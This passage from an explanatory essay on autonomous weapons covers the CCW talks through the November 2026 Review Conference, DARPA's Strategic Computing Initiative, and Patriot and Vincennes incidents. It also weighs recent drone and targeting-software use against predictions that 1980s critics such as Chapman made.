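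The update was due by 3 September 2026. It is uncertain whether the Pentagon met that deadline, and the latest confirmed version is the January 2023 text. Meanwhile, the department has been reorganising to buy and use these weapons faster. At the end of September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

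### The talks in Geneva

States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The parties add a separate protocol for each type of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. A protocol adopted in 1995 banned blinding lasers before any army had used them, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026.

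After three years of informal expert meetings, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. Another is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Chapman had made much the same point about accountability in 1986, but he saw it as a reason to reject the weapons rather than a condition for using them, as the CCW states did. The principles are not binding and do not specify how much control a person must have.

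In 2023 the parties gave the Group three years to draft the "elements" of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The Group worked through successive versions of a "rolling text" and adopted the result on 4 September 2026. A Japanese news report based largely on the conference documents, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), describes what the Group agreed. The text covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, but leaves out cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. It asks states to:

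- keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation;
- make it possible to stop or disable the weapon where feasible;
- guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

Much of this resembles the Pentagon's directive, which helps explain why the United States could accept it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of humanitarian law, objected that the Group had only restated general principles, without agreeing on any prohibitions. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. The second ban comes closest to turning the 1984 objection into law. According to the ICRC, that ban had wide support but did not get into the final text.

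Supporters of a treaty have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, though it is not binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The later votes were 161 to 3 in 2024 (13 abstentions), 156 to 5 in 2025 (8 abstentions) and 163 to 5 in 2026 (9 abstentions). The United States supported the first two resolutions and opposed the next two. The 2026 resolution called on the CCW's parties to begin negotiating an instrument, and Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus joined the United States in voting against it.

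### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, where they had to decide what the Group would do next. The proposals differed on what form the result should take and how soon it should be ready.

| | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
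| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft by the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft by the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 a year |

The decision goes further than the 2023 mandate, since the Group will now write the instrument itself and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. However, the decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The Group's next session begins on 1 March 2027.

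The United States argued that states could apply a non-binding document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It also said that autonomy, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, an argument close to Ronald Arkin's case for robots. Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

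**China** abstained on the 2026 resolution. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them, and defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover very little. One of its criteria was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so any weapon that a person could switch off would be exempt. **India** has called a binding treaty premature and prefers to keep the subject within the CCW. It voted against the 2023 resolution and abstained in 2024.

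The seven states that wanted a protocol by 2027 said that negotiators should settle the remaining questions instead of holding another round of discussion. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, also called for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaigners' own count of the treaty's supporters halfway through the conference. The figure is well below the 163 votes in New York, probably because the resolution did not commit anyone to a treaty and some UN members do not belong to the CCW.

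During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. The day after the conference ended, the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity but saw the large majority in favour of negotiations as a "strong signal".

That majority could not get its way because the CCW decides by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal. The parties could not even adopt the conference's agenda or rules of procedure. The final document does not name the states that objected. The Group must also adopt its 2028 report by consensus, so a state that opposes a protocol can block a recommendation for one.

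Japan's government has made the best case for the consensus rule. It told the UN in 2024 that consensus was essential for effective rules and that states with advanced technology had to take part. A protocol without the United States, Russia and China would leave most of the weapons that worry Japan unregulated. But the consensus rule also allows the states least willing to accept limits to delay the talks for as long as they like. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate among themselves outside the CCW, as other governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get a stronger text, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties.

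## Which of the early critics' predictions came true?

The critics were right that the Strategic Computing Initiative would not soon deliver the machines DARPA had promised, and that military computers would keep failing in situations their designers had not anticipated. But machines can now do much of what the programme attempted. The critics' predictions about losing control have a mixed record, because in the best-known accident the computer had the right information and the crew misread it.

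### What the Strategic Computing Initiative achieved

In 1984 Ornstein, Smith and Suchman criticized DARPA's plan for "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism, and a common if regrettable tendency to exaggerate". Salisbury (2020) quotes the line with approval in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*. The autonomous land vehicle is the best test of this criticism because DARPA set dated targets for that project. The agency wanted a scout that could cross more than thirty miles of battlefield by itself, at nearly forty miles an hour.

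Martin Marietta, the company that built the vehicle, first demonstrated it near Denver in May 1985. A video camera filmed the road, and software looked for the road's edges and plotted a path down the middle. If the software couldn't interpret a picture, it used a path based on earlier ones. The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, reports DARPA's claim that this was 100 times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle.

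The vehicle soon went faster, but it remained unreliable. Shadows, patches of new asphalt, and the low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the road all confused it. Researchers at the University of Maryland wrote several road-following programs in succession. The first sometimes computed a road that folded back under itself. The second worked only on flat ground, and the third handled hills but not curves. The fourth handled curves but ran too slowly to use.

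Jacky was right that the vehicle had fallen far short of the plan, but he understated its progress. Writing in January 1989, he mentioned only trials at "a couple of km per hour" and a press demonstration at which the vehicle ran off the road. In the summer of 1987, however, it had driven across open country on a route it chose from a digital map, steering around bushes, gullies and rocks. That November it reached 20 km/h on a road and avoided plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h. The Army had never asked for the vehicle, and one officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

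The pilot's associate also failed, although the Air Force wanted it. In a simulation in March 1988, it handled a stuck fuel valve and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight. Its designers expected faster computers to make up the difference, and computers improved about as quickly as they had forecast. According to the Good Science Project, the programme still failed around 1991, partly because the software could not recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where they would lead.

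The Navy's planning system was a clear success. Engineers tested it at Pearl Harbor on the same data that the Pacific Fleet's headquarters received, and by 1987 it could do in 90 minutes some planning tasks that had taken fifteen hours. Speech recognition also met its targets. A later addition, a logistics program called DART, helped plan the movement of American forces for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman write that DART "is said to have" repaid everything DARPA spent on AI under the initiative, but they don't report a calculation of their own.

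These results fit Chapman's observation that AI worked only where the variables stayed within a well-understood range, as they do in scheduling cargo but not in driving across a battlefield. He was too sceptical about battle management, however, since the Navy's system proved useful within a few years. *Computer technology* (Alic, 2003), a review of Roland and Shiman's book, argues that calling the whole programme a failure is misleading, because new military systems take 15 to 20 years to reach the field. Roland and Shiman point out that the initiative never produced the autonomous weapons CPSR had feared, so in the short run the critics' doubts about the technology were better founded than their alarm about it.

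### Able to do the task, but not reliable

The laser-guided bombs used in the 1991 Gulf War were far more accurate than the critics' general doubts about high technology would suggest. Television showed them hitting individual buildings, although only about 8 percent of the bombs dropped on Iraqi targets were precision-guided, according to *FAB / VOL. II*, an unsigned online history. For many Americans, the war seemed to settle whether computers would work in battle. But the bombs' success shows little about whether a computer could choose the target, because a person chose each building and someone had to keep a laser pointed at it.

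The Patriot, an American air-defence missile, is a better test, because its computer could identify an incoming missile and launch at it automatically. According to *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an Army history of the war, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, predicted that history would single out the Patriot as "the key". The Army first said that 96 percent of engagements with Iraq's Scud missiles had succeeded. POGO's *High Tech Weapons In Desert Storm* notes that the Pentagon later reduced this to "the majority".

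Two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied news footage of the engagements and reached a far lower figure. Defenders of the Patriot objected that such footage could not show what had happened. *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (1999) examined their objections in detail, found them "largely wanting", and concluded that the Army's scores flatly contradicted the video. Congress's auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. The Army had not collected the data needed to tell whether the rest had succeeded or failed.

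One undisputed failure came on 25 February 1991, when the Patriot battery guarding Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but one tenth has no exact binary form, so the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. After the battery had run for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

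The designers had expected crews to move the battery often and restart it. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. The delay recalls DARPA's radar story, but here it led to deaths. The soldiers in the barracks also depended for their safety on the reliability of a complex weapon, as Chapman had warned soldiers would.

Self-driving cars show the same combination of ability and unexpected failure. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University, which had worked on vision for DARPA's land vehicle, drove itself for 98 percent of a trip from Washington to San Diego. It struggled at night in Kansas on new asphalt that had no painted lines yet. By 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 rides a week in driverless cars. That December a power cut in San Francisco switched off the traffic lights, and many of its cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The cars could handle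 one dark traffic light, but during the outage they sent more requests for confirmation than Waymo's remote staff could quickly answer.

CPSR's writers often claimed both that a machine cannot do the task and that it will sometimes fail in ways nobody predicted. Progress has refuted the first claim, at least for driving on ordinary roads, but not the second. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, makes the same distinction about weapons. He assumes that a weapon works lawfully under normal conditions and asks how much damage it could do under abnormal ones before a person could correct it. Many copies might fail at once, as Waymo's cars did.

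Scharre also wrote that autonomous systems lack the common sense to step outside their instructions. This was a fair description in 2016, but today's general-purpose AI models can handle many situations that nobody prepared them for. Failures may therefore become rarer, but the 1984 argument holds as long as some remain. How much those failures matter depends on what the machine controls.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot

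On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and can direct missiles at them. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.

The airliner was sending a civilian identification code, but an operator on the Vincennes reported a military code associated with F-14 fighters. The Navy's investigators thought he had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew radioed warnings and got no reply. Some of the crew then called out that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, as if to attack, although Aegis had recorded it climbing steadily. The captain, Will Rogers, believed his crew and ordered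 two missiles fired about seven minutes after the airliner had taken off.

The investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread the data. The displays did not help, because the large screens showed an aircraft's position but not its altitude. Operators had to read the altitude from small screens and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

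This case only partly fits the critics' prediction. People controlled the decision throughout, and the machine had the right answer. A computer that had compared the altitudes and warned the captain might have saved the airliner. But the crew had to make sense of a complex system within minutes, and they failed.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery's computer near the Kuwaiti border wrongly classified a British Tornado returning to base as a radar-homing missile, based on its speed and descent. The crew checked for a friendly identification signal but received none, because the Tornado's equipment was not working. They had about a minute to decide and thought the missile was coming for them. They fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry criticised both the crew's training and the computer's criteria, which were too broad for the weapons Iraq had.

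On 2 April Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The computer had again misclassified an aircraft as a missile. In his later book *Army of None*, Scharre writes that the crew received an order to make their launchers ready, but not to fire. The crew lost control because the system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army trained crews to trust its software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 there were few Iraqi missiles and many friendly aircraft in the sky. The training helped cause the loss of the Tornado, although telling crews to trust the computer more might have prevented the Vincennes disaster.

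### Autonomous weapons and targeting software in recent wars

Russell says autonomous weapons are "already being used in some current conflicts", but most of the well-documented cases involve weapons that finish an attack a person has begun. In Ukraine, a pilot flies a small drone through its camera feed and marks a vehicle on the screen. Software keeps the vehicle in view and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

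In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones launched from lorries. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost their signal and continued along planned routes under software control. Under the Pentagon's definitions, drones like these are semi-autonomous if a person has picked the target. But nobody can call off the attack if a civilian approaches after the link is lost.

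It is less certain whether a drone has ever chosen a human target by itself. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that the drones were operating autonomously when they attacked, or that they killed anyone.

In Gaza, the argument is about software that recommends targets, which Israel's army acknowledges using. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* quoted six unnamed intelligence officers who said that one such system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about twenty seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target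 independently.

The officers and the army agree that people approved the strikes, but disagree about how carefully they did so. If the officers' account is accurate, human approval had become a formality. The officers also said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a single junior militant, which the army denied. Their claim resembles Chapman's evidence that people who kill from a distance use more firepower. But commanders set any such limit, and they could have set a lower one while using the same software.

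The United States uses similar software. A US Central Command official said in February 2024 that AI had helped find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people had checked each target. She added that, in the command's tests, software that proposed an order of attack or the best weapon often did worse than people. Chapman had doubted that computers could manage battles on incomplete information, and he was still right about that task, at least in early 2024.

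### What the critics did not foresee

CPSR's writers pictured autonomous weapons as expensive machines for a war between superpowers. The drones that Ukrainian pilots fly into vehicles often cost a few hundred dollars, and Ukraine's government said it built more than two million drones in 2024. Armed groups have drones too, and by early 2017 Islamic State fighters were dropping grenades from shop-bought ones in Mosul. Most of these weapons have needed a pilot, but guidance software can be added cheaply. American scientists could not have kept such weapons out of other hands by refusing military work.

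The critics also did not expect machine learning to replace hand-written rules, which covered only the cases programmers had thought of. In 1988, the year DARPA cancelled its land vehicle, a Carnegie Mellon student named Dean Pomerleau used about 1,200 simulated road images to train a small neural network to steer. Nobody had to write a rule for finding the edge of the road. By 1990 his system was ready to drive on the Pennsylvania Turnpike.

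This removed one reason for the critics' doubts but created another. An engineer can read a rule and see what it leaves out, but it is much harder to tell what a network has learned from its examples, or what it will do with a picture unlike any of them.

The critics' fear that the military would dominate AI research did not come true either. Commercial companies now lead the field and sell mainly to civilians, so they and their employees have gained some power to refuse military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. But the project continued with other contractors, so private funding did not separate AI research from war. The Pentagon can now buy technology that civilian customers have largely paid for.

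### Did Chapman change his mind?

After leaving CPSR, Chapman worked mostly on civilian technology policy, including internet access for poor neighbourhoods and rural Texas. He still lectured on security at courses run by ISODARCO, an Italian disarmament organisation, as late as winter 2009. Latella organised two of these courses with him.

The 2002 course dealt with the "revolution in military affairs", the theory that precise weapons and computer networks would make war quick and decisive. The course's subtitle, "Real Threats and Virtual Myths", suggests that the organisers remained sceptical. Chapman also co-wrote the preface to the resulting book, *Cyberwar, Netwar and the Revolution in Military Affairs* (Halpin, Trevorrow and colleagues, 2006), according to ISODARCO's *TRENTO 2002*. The book went well beyond autonomous weapons to cover computer attacks, surveillance and civil rights.

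In 1986 Chapman predicted that automated systems would increase the "complexity, confusion and destructiveness of war". The theorists of the 1990s promised clean, quick wars, but Laird (2026), in *From Revolution to Reality*, judges that these did not follow. This supports Chapman's prediction of greater confusion, though it does not show that computers caused the confusion.

Latella mentions no change in Chapman's views, but his talk was a tribute, and the passages he quotes all date from the 1980s. He recalls that in the late 1990s American military agencies showed his institute a film about the battlefield of the future, with the same scenes Chapman had described in 1986. About ten years later he saw essentially the same film again. In January 2011, a month after Chapman's death, Latella himself applied Chapman's warning about killing from a distance to drones.
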